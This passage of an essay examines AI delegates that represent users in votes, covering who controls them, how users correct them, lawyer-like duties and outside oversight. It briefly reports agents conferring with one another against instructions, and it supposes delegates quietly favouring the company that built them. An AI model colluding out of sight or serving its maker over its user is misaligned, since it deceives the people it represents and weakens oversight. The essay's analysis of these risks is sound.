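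Agreement between agents can also be misleading. In Free Systems' *Things Are Getting Stranger*, Hall describes agents that discussed their answers with one another when they weren't supposed to. The researchers then couldn't tell whether the agents really agreed or one model had pulled the others towards its position.

### Who controls the delegate

People would use an AI delegate because they can't watch their representatives closely. But they can't watch the delegate closely either, so they have a new principal-agent problem. The company that owns the underlying model can also change how the delegate behaves. Hall asks what would happen if a user told a delegate to file a complaint against that company. A vote on compulsory testing of AI models would create the same conflict for millions of users at once. An AI company has to persuade human legislators, but it might be able to influence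 a legislature of delegates just by updating its software.

Users could limit this problem by correcting their delegates. Fulay and colleagues suggest that a delegate should report each vote with its reasons so that its user can correct mistakes. Habermolt lets people correct their delegates and emails them the position they are most likely to disagree with. Low and Duys found that getting people to come back was at least as hard as representing them accurately. They warn that a delegate nobody corrects will come to reflect the company that built its model. Voters who don't have time to follow their legislator may also lack the time to supervise a delegate.

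Hall therefore wants delegates to owe their users something like a lawyer's duty to a client, with technical safeguards that make any breach detectable. He also suggests tools that detect when a delegate's values have drifted, and warnings when a small change in wording would reverse its advice. Until these exist, he recommends using AI as one adviser among several and leaving the vote to a person. Lavi hopes openly available models will free people from depending on large companies, though most users would still need someone to run the delegate for them.

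The companies' published principles offer weaker protection, because each company writes and enforces its own and can change them. Hall proposes outside bodies with the power to stop a company, perhaps on condition that its competitors accept the same oversight. Giving governments more control is also risky, because regulators may try to rewrite these principles to confine models to certain values and perspectives, as Lawfare warns. An AI delegate that a government could adjust in this way would be a poor judge of that government's record.

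Users could partly protect themselves by running their delegate on models from two competing companies and voting themselves whenever the two disagree. This could reveal a model that favours its own maker, but not a bias that both models share, like the one in the Japanese audit.
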